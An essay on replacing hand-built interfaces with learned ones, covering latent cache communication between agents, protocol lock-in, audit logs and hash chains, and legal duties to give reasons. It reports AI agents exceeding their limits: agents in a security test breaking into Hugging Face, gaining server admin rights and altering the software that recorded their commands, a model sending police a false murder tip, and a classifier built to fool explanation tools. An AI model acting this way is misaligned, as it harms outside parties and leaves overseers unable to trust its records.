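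In one experiment, only the sender saw a list pairing nonsense names with nonsense signal words, and the receiver had to say which of four names went with a word. With LatentMAS, the main model was right all 1,500 times. When the sender had seen an irrelevant list instead, the receiver scored 23% to 25%, about what guessing would give.

On ordinary questions that the receiver could solve alone, having the correct cache made almost no difference. In all seven tests with Qwen models, swapping the cache had an effect smaller than 2.8 points, the average gain LatentMAS claims over text. A test on another model family also found no advantage, but could not rule one out as firmly. On medical questions, blanking the cache lowered the score by 14.7 points, while swapping in the wrong one lowered it by 0.4. Evidently the receiver benefited from having a well-formed cache, almost regardless of whether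 it was the correct one.

Two other systems did worse on the test with private information. KVComm, which sends the caches of selected layers, scored about 32% with the right cache and 23% with the wrong one. Cache-to-Cache scored about 23% with either. That may be unsurprising, since Fu and colleagues designed it for models that read the same input. Cheng and colleagues do not conclude that its published gains are false. These results do not affect the savings in time and tokens.

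The audit shows a problem with using latent communication to replace protocols between firms. A message's content helps most when the sender knows something the receiver doesn't. That is usually the case between firms, but agents at different firms are also the least likely to run the same model.

One model's key-value cache may not fit into another model, because the two can have different numbers of layers or different sizes of key and value. *KVMARK* (2026) notes that caches do fit when all agents share one architecture. But even a cache that fits may not be usable, because each model develops its own internal code during training, so the same number in the same place can stand for different things. LatentMAS avoids the problem by using copies of one model. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes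 a newer design that also uses copies of one model but sends the cache of a single layer, which cuts the traffic by a factor of 28 to 36. Systems that combine different models need a trained adapter.

Training an adapter can take little computing. One version of Latent Cache Flow took about four and a half hours on a single processor, though the models were very small. The greater difficulty is that both the training and the exchange require access to the inner workings of both models, which companies that sell the use of their models generally keep private. The number of adapters also grows quickly with the number of models. If 100 firms used 100 different models, a separate adapter for every sender and receiver would mean 9,900 of them, and each new model version would make 198 obsolete.

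Firms would also have to trust each other more. The receiving model continues from the cache as if it had produced the contents itself, so a firm that accepts a cache lets an outsider write into its model's working memory, with no text to inspect first. Liu concludes that language is better for communication between organisations and wherever people need to oversee the exchange, and that latent messages suit tightly coupled agents whose intermediate work no user needs to see.

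### Lock-in among 100 firms

Even if researchers solved these technical problems, a learned protocol that worked better could still fail, because a protocol's value depends on who else uses it.

In a simple example, 100 firms all use the same hand-built protocol. The protocol itself is worth 1.0 to each firm, and each partner the firm can reach adds 0.02. With 99 partners, each firm gets 1.0 + 0.02 × 99 = 2.98. A learned protocol then appears that is worth 1.3 by itself but is incompatible with the first. If *k* firms switch, each of them gets 1.3 + 0.02(*k* − 1), and each firm that stays gets 1.0 + 0.02(99 − *k*).

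| Firms that have moved | Value to a firm that moved | Value to a firm that stayed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2.98 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 2.96 |
| 42 | 2.12 | 2.14 |
| 43 | 2.14 | 2.12 |
| 86 | 3.00 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 3.28 | – |

A firm that moves to the learned protocol alone loses more than half its value. While 42 or fewer firms have moved, those that stayed are better off than the movers, who would like to go back. Once 43 have moved, the remaining firms gain by following, and the learned protocol takes over. The first 43 are still worse off than they were at the start until 86 firms have moved, so they would need to be confident that the rest will follow.

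This would be bad for the firms, since all 100 would be better off on the new protocol. Economists have long disputed whether markets really get stuck like this, and the most famous example is the keyboard. Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that the QWERTY layout survived because typists learned the layout that offices had, and offices bought the layout that typists knew. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

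Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the example in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found the Navy study badly designed and suspected the involvement of August Dvorak, who invented the rival layout and was a Navy officer at the time. A 1956 government study compared typists who retrained on Dvorak with typists who got extra practice on QWERTY, and found no advantage in switching. On this evidence, QWERTY may have won without being much worse. Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that when a better standard is valuable enough, someone can profit by helping people switch.

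In the example, an AI company that owned the learned protocol might well find it a good investment to compensate the first 43 firms for a full year of losses. That would cost about 36 units (43 × 0.84), and the completed switch is worth 30 units a year to the firms together. If a few companies supply most firms with their models, many firms already run the same model without any agreement between them, and their supplier could let them exchange caches without an adapter. Lock-in therefore protects a hand-built protocol much better against small rivals than against a dominant supplier.

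Translators weaken it further. If a firm on the learned protocol can still reach everyone else through a translator, it gains by switching alone once the translator preserves more than about 85% of each link's value, because 1.3 + 0.85 × 1.98 is just over 2.98. Language models already have such a translator, since they can all write text and fill in MCP requests. A firm can pass caches among its own agents and use the common format with everyone else. If latent communication spreads, it will probably spread this way. The hand-built format would remain as a fallback for all parties, but it might carry a shrinking share of the traffic.

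### Learned codecs

Learned codecs have already begun to outperform hand-designed ones at compressing images and video. A codec turns a picture into a compact file and back, and anyone who receives the file needs a matching decoder. Engineers designed the familiar codecs by hand. In 2018 David Minnen, Johannes Ballé and George Toderici reported the first learned image codec to beat BPG, a strong hand-designed format, on both of the usual measures of quality. In 2023 Jiahao Li, Bin Li and Yan Lu reported a learned video codec that beat the experimental successor to the newest hand-designed standard on one of those measures.

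JPEG AI, the first international standard for learned image compression, came out in early 2025, about seven years after the first of these results. Its committee claimed nearly 30% better compression than the best existing alternatives, but no major browser could display the files at that point.

Lock-in is one explanation for the delay in adopting learned formats, but learned decoders also need far more computation, which is a performance reason. New hand-designed formats have also had trouble displacing one that every device can read, so the delay doesn't show that people distrust learned formats in particular. JPEG XL, for example, is hand-designed and compresses much better than the original JPEG of 1992, but Google removed trial support for it from Chrome around the end of 2022, citing too little interest from others, and reconsidered only in 2025.

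JPEG AI does more to weaken the argument for hand-built interfaces. The standard includes a trained decoder with fixed weights, so that every device can use the same one. Encoder makers can still improve their encoders. The engineers had to take more care over details such as rounding than they would with a hand-designed format, because two devices that round a number differently in the wrong place can decode the same file into different pictures. But the content of the shared format came largely from training. Coordination requires a public format that stays the same, and people can create one by freezing a learned part or by designing it by hand.

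If agent developers agreed on one common internal code and published it, each model would need only an adapter into the code and another out of it, so 100 models would need 200 adapters instead of 9,900. Liu lists alignment across different architectures as an unsolved problem. A frozen code would also be harder to amend than MCP, where a developer can add a new field and explain in a sentence what it means.

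## Audit logs

An audit log matters when people disagree about what an AI system did. Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices, and at the end of the year $810 is missing. The company, its supplier and the firm that sold the agent may blame one another, and each would benefit from a record that favoured it.

### What makes a record usable as evidence

A record is good evidence if someone who distrusts its keeper can still rely on it. It has to be complete, because if the keeper chose what to log, a missing entry doesn't show that nothing happened. Each entry needs a timestamp, because a manager's approval counts for little if it came an hour after the payment. The log should be append-only, so that people can add entries but not change or remove old ones, and a correction leaves the original mistake visible. The system being recorded must not be able to tamper with the log or whatever writes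 it. An agent that keeps its own log could leave out a payment, and an agent with administrator rights over the log's server could delete the entry later.

Real logs meet these conditions to different degrees. The session log in Managed Agents, which is append-only and stored apart from the running agent, does well on most of them. But the log lasts only until the customer deletes the session, according to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026). Letting customers delete sessions is sensible for a product that holds so much of their data, but it would not reassure a supplier who suspects the customer.

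### A hash chain on three agent actions

A *hash chain* makes changes to old entries easy to detect. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and each entry in the chain stores the fingerprint of the entry before it.

Real hash functions are too long to work through by hand, but a toy version shows the idea. It multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the number in the new entry, and keeps the last three digits as the new entry's fingerprint. The chain starts from 000.

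| Agent's action | Previous fingerprint, stored in the entry | Calculation | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened invoice 412 | 000 | 0 × 7 + 412 = 412 | 412 |
| Paid $90 | 412 | 412 × 7 + 90 = 2,974 | 974 |
| Sent receipt 358 | 974 | 974 × 7 + 358 = 7,176 | 176 |

Suppose an employee who stole $810 changes the payment to $900. The payment's fingerprint becomes 784, because 412 × 7 + 900 = 3,784. The receipt entry still contains 974, so anyone who recalculates the chain will see the mismatch. To hide the change, the thief must also put 784 into the receipt entry, which changes the receipt's own fingerprint from 176 to 846. In a longer log, the thief would have to rewrite every later entry.

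The toy function is easy to cheat because a payment of $1,090 would also give 974. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit fingerprint and was designed to prevent anyone from finding two texts with the same one.

Even with a perfect hash function, a hash chain can't detect every problem in a log. It doesn't reveal actions the harness never logged, and it preserves any false entries the harness wrote. Someone who controls every copy can also edit an entry, recalculate the hashes from that point on in well under a second, and present a chain with no mismatches.

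Outside copies help with the last of these. If the company sends its latest fingerprint to an auditor every hour, the auditor holds 176 and can detect the thief's rewritten chain because it ends in 846. The auditor can do this without seeing the entries. Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking records in this way in 1991, and their company later printed a fingerprint each week in *The New York Times*, where no one could replace it unnoticed. A fingerprint can show only that something has changed. Recovering the original requires a full copy, and detecting an action that nobody logged requires a separate record kept by someone else, such as the bank's list of payments.

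### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires "high-risk" systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). These systems include many used in hiring, lending and policing. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to monitoring by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

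Article 12 is mostly general, but it sets a specific minimum for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The log must record the start and end of each use, the database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. A person the system wrongly matched could learn a lot from this log. But the minimum doesn't include inputs that produced no match, so the log might not show how many faces the system scanned.

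Article 19, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints in *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs under their control. Article 26(6), on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires the same of deployers. Both groups must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep them with the records that financial law already requires.

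None of the three articles requires a hash chain, an outside copy or a recorder that the AI system cannot alter. An ordinary editable file seems to satisfy their wording, though technical standards may require more. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for those in Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

### An older duty on stockbrokers

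American brokers have had a stricter duty for decades under Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which requires them to keep business communications for three years and many of their ledgers for six. From 1997, firms that kept these records electronically had to use a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since 2023, they have been able to instead keep an audit trail that lets an examiner recreate the original of any changed or deleted record.

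The SEC uses the records in routine inspections and in investigations of fraud and other misconduct. It also punishes firms for missing records, even if it cannot prove that they concealed anything. In December 2021, JPMorgan's brokerage arm paid the SEC $125 million after admitting that employees had discussed business in personal text messages, WhatsApp messages and private emails that the firm had not preserved. Many other firms later paid penalties for the same failure.

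Unerasable storage did not help here because the messages never reached it. The hash chain has the same gap, which the SEC addressed by imposing costly penalties for incomplete records. Without such penalties, an AI company might find it cheaper to keep no record than an embarrassing one.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outside researchers study the incident on its premises for six days over three visits. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually open account of which records the researchers had and lacked.

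The investigators began with about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, it added an overlapping set of 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used a particular message board. In total, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files.

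The larger set led them to revise the report considerably. For example, they at first thought "PHASEONE" in the messages referred to a project stage, but on the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name.

Having two records also let them check how complete the transcripts were. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Resets of the agents' containers had wiped some of the rest. A large share of the agents' runs also ended at the same time early on 12 July, and METR does not know why.

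The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions, although one of the investigators' tasks was to establish the order of events. OpenAI told them that recovering the timestamps was not feasible with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them instead, and checked their method against exact timestamps that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions.

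In at least 96 transcripts, a little over 7%, some recorded commands were not the ones that had run, because agents had interfered with the software that carried out their commands. A hash chain would not have caught this, because the entries were false when they were first recorded. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this kind, but could not rule out subtler interference.

The copy of the message board dated from 20 July, and by 19 July agents had administrator rights over the servers that held it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had materially altered the board but couldn't rule it out. Fingerprints of the board, taken regularly and stored outside OpenAI, could have shown whether anyone had changed the older messages.

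Keeping the log out of the agents' reach seemed to help. Agents could edit log files inside their own containers, but the investigators worked from transcripts kept elsewhere and found no case of an agent successfully editing those afterwards.

Nearly all the evidence came from OpenAI. The investigators could request data but had no direct access to the company's systems, and they relied on its assurance that the transcripts were unredacted. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company also hired the security firm CrowdStrike, among other advisers, to validate key findings of its own inquiry. The transcripts match Hugging Face's report that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, so at least one date has outside support.

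### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, during an automated test at Anthropic, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October (CBS News, 2026).

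The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police copy didn't identify the sender because the form's name and contact fields were empty. Anthropic's record could connect the tip to a model and a test, but couldn't show what the police had done with it.

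Anthropic could still quote the tip in October, so it evidently had a record all along. But it failed to detect the tip promptly, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Members of the US Congress noted in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar that, by Anthropic's own account, an incident from April went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began to review its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. It scanned 481 million transcripts and found four models that had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. A company can search only the transcripts it has kept. The AI Act probably doesn't require companies to keep logs of internal tests, and a firm that deleted its logs after the Act's six-month minimum could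 not search any further back.

The letter also complains that Anthropic would not give Congress information it had asked for.

### Can a model-written summary replace the log?

A raw log can be almost unreadable, but a learned component can make it useful. Most of the transcripts in the Hugging Face case were very long, often many millions of tokens each. The investigators had AI agents read them and report back, and think a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without this help. A good summary is more useful than a thousand transcripts to someone who wants to know what happened.

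One reason is that the model under investigation may also be the one writing the summary. The investigators' analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack. One attacking agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem. The investigators found no sign that either analysis agent had lied, but they could tell that the write-up was misleading only because they could compare it with the transcript.

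A company could avoid the conflict of interest by having an unrelated model write the summary, but this would not prevent honest mistakes. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The other difficulty is that the writer of a summary has to decide what matters before anyone knows what the dispute will be about. The instructions for the Philadelphia test were to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages. A summary could have accurately said that the model did this on several hundred pages without mentioning the tip. If the log still exists, someone can write another summary to answer a new question.

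A summary can supplement an audit log but can't replace it when people may later dispute the facts. When little is at stake, a summary may be enough.

### What logs cost

O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in AI capabilities must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise the systems. Audit logs require almost no trade-off between the two. Writing an entry takes a tiny fraction of the time a model needs to produce its next step, and the agent works just as well with the log as without it, so *g* is close to zero in the condition for when an owner keeps a part.

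Logs are also useful to the firms that keep them. Anthropic uses the session log to resume interrupted work, to let developers debug their agents, and to improve the agents' memory between sessions. The survival of audit logs would therefore be weak evidence that firms will also keep structures that make their systems noticeably worse. Logs kept for commercial reasons may also be inadequate for audits, since a developer debugging an agent has little need for a copy held by an outside party or for records several years old.

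The main drawbacks of audit logs are the storage they need and the risk of exposing private information and trade secrets. For text, storage is usually the smallest problem. If the 1,300 Hugging Face transcripts averaged five million tokens, at about four bytes each, they would take up 26 gigabytes, which costs less than a dollar a month at common cloud prices. The investigators used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI to analyse the transcripts and the message board. Logs of agents that work through a screen need more space because a full record includes screenshots.

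An agent's log may contain medical questions, private emails and the names of people who never agreed to use the agent. Keeping this data permanently in an append-only log conflicts with European data-protection law, which forbids organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it and in many cases lets people demand its deletion.

Engineers can reduce the conflict by putting only fingerprints in the chain and storing the contents separately, so that deleting someone's data leaves the chain intact. They also need to mix a secret random value into each fingerprint and delete it along with the data. Otherwise, an outsider could find a phone number by calculating the fingerprint of every possible number until one matches. After the deletion, auditors can use the log to prove only that something happened at a certain time.

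Trade secrecy limits who can check the record. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the METR report apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report. Secrecy can also protect outsiders. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) omits the names of the organisations that Anthropic's models affected, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in those organisations' systems and partly at their request.

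The METR investigators also acknowledge that not wanting to discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their decisions in drafting the report, though they stand by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right to the records would have less need to worry about future invitations. According to the practitioners' blog datenschutz notizen, the AI Act will give regulators this right for high-risk systems by requiring providers to grant them access to the logs during an inquiry.

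## Decision rules and reasons that the law requires people to understand

An audit log can prove that a bank's system refused a loan, but the applicant may still not know why. Laws deal with this through three duties, which people often lump together as "explainability". A *readable-rule duty* requires the decision rule to be simple enough for a person to apply by hand and get the same result. A *reasons duty* requires whoever makes a decision to tell the person affected what it was based on. A *documentation duty* requires an organisation to record how it built, tested and ran its system.

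Only the duty to use readable rules forces anyone to keep a hand-built part or replace it with an equally simple learned one. The makers of a neural network can document its training data, tests and known weaknesses, and the AI Act requires this documentation, along with logs, for high-risk systems. Giving reasons is harder. A lender can always send a letter giving reasons for a decision, but if a learned model made the decision, it may be difficult to tell whether those reasons are accurate.

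Laws rarely require decision rules to be readable, and France has probably come closest to doing so. In June 2018 its Constitutional Council accepted that public bodies could make some decisions about individuals entirely by algorithm, provided they could explain to each person, intelligibly and in detail, how the algorithm had handled the case. It also concluded that such a decision cannot rest solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the body's control and approval. This still allows learned components. A tax office could train a model, freeze it, approve it and use it, as long as it could explain the results well enough.

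### Reasons for refusing a loan

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, have required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. A lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days, and the reasons must be specific. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough, according to the text quoted in *Reg B adverse action*, a discussion among bank compliance staff.

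The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the regulation and explains it in an official commentary. *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender must give a principal reason even if it would puzzle the applicant, as the age of a car might. The bureau thinks that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding "too short". A lender can therefore comply while keeping its formula and weights secret.

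A scorecard, which gives points for each factor and adds them up, makes the duty easy to meet. Suppose a lender's scorecard has three factors and a pass mark of 100, and an applicant scores 80.

| Factor | Maximum | Applicant | Below maximum | Average near the pass mark | Below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 60 | 20 | 40 | 44 | 24 |
| Time in current job | 50 | 45 | 5 | 36 | –9 |
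| Debt compared with income | 40 | 15 | 25 | 25 | 10 |

The applicant lost the most points on payment history and debt, so those are the principal reasons. This method compares each score with the maximum. The two methods that the commentary describes instead compare each score with an average, either among applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark or among all applicants. With the averages in the table, both give the same reasons.

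The reasons could easily have been different. If applicants near the pass mark averaged only 14 points for debt, this applicant would be slightly above average on it, and payment history would be the only reason left. A factor on which nearly everyone loses 25 points does little to explain why one person failed. Under the commentary, a lender may use either average, or any other method that gives substantially similar results. Even with a simple hand-built rule, the principal reasons depend partly on whom the lender compares the applicant with.

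The scorecard's great advantage is that its points add up. An applicant loses the same 40 points for payment history whatever their job or debts.

### Estimating the reasons for a learned model's decision

In a learned model, the effect of one factor often depends on the others, which makes the reasons for a decision ambiguous. Suppose a model gives a typical successful applicant 100 points and approves anyone with at least 70. Another applicant has a new job, a new address and some missed payments. The model has learned to score a new job and a new address as signs of the same instability, so having either or both lowers the score by 30 points. The missed payments lower it by another 20. The applicant scores 50 and is rejected, and the lender has to identify the reasons.

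One method changes a single factor from the successful applicant's value to the refused applicant's, and another does the reverse, starting with the refused applicant. A third uses *Shapley values*, which come from game theory and are the basis of SHAP, a popular explanation tool. It introduces the refused applicant's factors one by one, in every possible order, and averages the points lost to each. The new job lowers the score by 30 points if it comes before the new address and by nothing if it comes after, so its average loss is 15 points.

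| Method | New job | New address | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change one factor of the successful applicant | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Change one factor of the refused applicant | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Shapley values | 15 | 15 | 20 |

Under the first method, a lender giving two reasons would name the job and the address and leave out the missed payments. Changing one factor of the refused applicant gives the missed payments as the only reason. Shapley values rank the missed payments first, with the job and address tied for second.

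These calculations are all correct, but they measure different things about the same model. An applicant who wants to know what to fix learns most from changing the refused application, because without the missed payments it would have scored 70 and passed. The same result would badly mislead an applicant who wants to know whether the lender held a recent move against them. On a scorecard, where the points are added together, all three methods would have agreed once the lender had chosen which successful applicant to compare with.

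The problem is worse with real models. With 1,000 inputs, the number of possible combinations has more than 300 digits, so software has to approximate. It also has to replace the values it removes, and may end up testing the model on people who couldn't exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues found that popular explanation methods often disagreed about which factors mattered most. Most of the data scientists they interviewed had encountered such disagreements and had no principled way to resolve them.

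A dishonest lender could exploit this weakness. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built a classifier that judged people in a criminal-justice dataset by race alone. The explanation tools test a classifier on artificial cases. This classifier could detect those cases and used a harmless factor for them instead. The tools then often reported the harmless factor as the main reason for decisions that depended on race.

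Carelessness is probably more common than fraud. According to JD Supra's *CFS Bites of the Month*, CFPB examiners found car lenders using models with more than a thousand input variables, and some lenders had never checked whether their method of selecting reasons gave accurate results. The CFPB had not prescribed a method for learned models, though LexBlog reported that its examiners would look for evidence of testing and validation.

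An engineer can test an explanation tool by building an artificial model whose true reasons are known and checking whether the tool finds them. They can also test a refusal letter by changing the factors it cites and seeing whether the decision changes. So a legal duty to give reasons doesn't rule out learned models, but an outsider needs access to the model to check a letter. With a scorecard, they would need only the card, the application and the averages.

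### US guidance since 2025

The CFPB issued two circulars on how the duty applies to AI. Circular 2022-03 said that using a complex algorithm does not excuse lenders from giving reasons. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that a lender may not just tick the closest reason on the bureau's sample form. For example, if an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, giving the reason as "insufficient projected income" would probably break the law, even if the lender saw the profession as a guide to future income.

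The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with many other guidance documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. In its notice, quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the bureau described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final" but said it should not enforce or rely on the documents. According to the National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the bureau did not dispute the documents' contents in that notice.

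The duty to give specific and accurate reasons still applied after the withdrawal, because it comes from the statute and Regulation B, and the circulars never imposed legal requirements of their own. It also remained in place after a major revision of Regulation B in April 2026. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* lists the provisions on refusal notices among those the bureau left untouched, and the changes described in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* do not affect them.

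The revision may still make the letters less useful. Since 21 July, the regulation has stated that the Act does not cover lending practices that appear neutral but harm one group more than others. An applicant who learns of such a practice from a letter has weaker grounds to sue under federal credit law, unless a court rejects the bureau's reading. A lawsuit to overturn the new rule is pending, and some state laws still allow these claims.

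It is unclear whether the CFPB has issued new guidance on AI. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, told mortgage lenders that Circular 2026-03, issued on 5 May 2026, held them fully responsible for the reasons behind a model's refusals. The CFPB's *Recent updates* page had no such entry on 2 December. The missing entry is only weak evidence that the circular doesn't exist, because the page also omits the April revision, and Ncontracts reports that the bureau began removing thousands of pages from its website in May. But Liput's description fits Circular 2022-03 so closely that the column may have the wrong number and date. Without official confirmation, lenders should not treat Circular 2026-03 as real, though they have to give accurate reasons for refusals whether or not it exists.

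### The Austrian phone contract

European law gives people a right to an explanation that goes further in some ways. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing too low. The customer, known as CK, asked how Dun & Bradstreet had arrived at her score. It told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

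An Austrian court found this inadequate, but CK then had trouble getting the decision enforced. Another court, in Vienna, asked an expert what the firm would have to disclose. The expert's list included the data about CK, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. It also included the scores the firm had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check whether hers was consistent with them. Disclosing all this would have come close to a duty to provide a readable rule.

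The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. Simply handing over an algorithm does not meet this standard. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets it.

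This weakens the argument for hand-built rules. A firm with a readable formula can't comply by publishing it, since most people would not understand it without help. The court suggested that a firm could tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. This works for learned models too, because an engineer can run any model again with, say, a different income. But in the example with the new job, the applicant would have passed either without the missed payments or with more time at both the job and the address. The firm could choose which of these to mention, and might prefer the less embarrassing one.

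The words "actually applied" are therefore important to the ruling. There were signs that the result the firm had reported to CK did not match the real one. According to Mondaq's account, the firm has to explain how it reached the real one. A fluent but false explanation would not comply, so courts will sometimes need a way to compare an explanation with the system behind it.

Under the judgment, a firm that considers the information a trade secret must give it to a court or data-protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law may not, as Austrian law did, deny the customer access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake.

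Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people significantly affected by a decision that relied on a high-risk system the right to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. According to agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act Article 86*, they must ask the organisation that used the system, not the company that built it. A bank that buys a credit model therefore needs enough information from the seller to answer. Credit scoring of individuals counts as high-risk, except when it is used to detect fraud, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

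It is less clear when people can start to use this right. A package of amendments postponed the main rules for such systems to December 2027. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The package postponed only particular obligations and left the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 unchanged, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains. Article 86 is not in the chapter that contains the postponed obligations, but it applies only to systems that the chapter defines as high-risk. A bank could argue that nobody can invoke Article 86 until the postponed rules apply.

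### The Houston teachers' scores

Reasons are of limited use to someone who suspects the score itself is wrong. The school district in Houston, Texas, used a system called EVAAS to rate teachers by how their pupils' test results compared with expectations, and teachers with low ratings could lose their jobs. The software company SAS ran the calculation and kept its code secret. Teachers received their scores, but neither they nor the district could reproduce them.

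Their union sued. In May 2017 a federal judge, Stephen Smith, dismissed most of the claims but let one go to trial. It alleged that the district was denying teachers due process by giving them no meaningful way to check scores that could end their employment. The judge noted that a typing mistake or a bug in the code could make a score wrong. SAS was free to keep its secrets, but a public employer might then have to stop basing dismissals on its scores. The two sides settled that October, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores while teachers could not verify them.

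EVAAS was a fairly conventional statistical model that was impossible to check because it was secret, so the case was not clearly a victory for readable rules. Publishing the formula would not have been enough to let teachers check their scores, because each score depended on data about a great many other pupils and teachers. Correcting one teacher's score could change everyone else's. A teacher would have needed an expert with the data and the software, and an expert with the same access could also rerun a neural network.

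The case therefore supports a right to verification, which is more demanding than a right to reasons but does not require the rule to be simple. A simple rule mainly makes verification cheaper, because a teacher on an ordinary salary can check a simple calculation alone but will need a union to pay for an expert to check a complex one.

### Who gets the next liver

The strongest case for a readable rule may be the allocation of livers for transplant, where everyone on the waiting list is competing with everyone else. Since 2002 the United States has ranked most adult patients with chronic liver disease by a score called MELD, which predicts how likely they are to die soon without a transplant. The original formula used three blood tests:

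MELD = 3.78 × ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 × ln(INR) + 9.57 × ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Here ln is the natural logarithm, bilirubin reflects how well the liver clears waste, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine reflects kidney function. A patient with a bilirubin of 3.0, an INR of 1.5 and a creatinine of 1.2 gets 4.15 + 4.54 + 1.74 + 6.43 = 16.86, which rounds to 17. If creatinine rises to 2.0, the score becomes 22. Patients can work this out with a calculator and see which test moved them up the list.

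MELD is a readable formula that fits on one line, but it is only partly hand-built. Researchers chose the tests and learned the multipliers from data on patients' survival, and officials then added limits, such as a maximum score of 40. Federal regulations require priority rankings to use objective and measurable medical criteria as far as possible, and the transplant network has to put changes out for public comment. The regulations do not require a formula that people can work out by hand.

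In 2019 Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues published OPOM, a larger learned alternative to MELD, in the *American Journal of Transplantation*. It predicts whether a candidate will die or become too sick for a transplant within three months. In the standard simulator of US liver allocation, OPOM led to about 418 fewer deaths a year than MELD. In the late 2010s roughly 2,500 to 3,000 candidates a year died waiting or became too sick for a transplant, so such a reduction would be very large.

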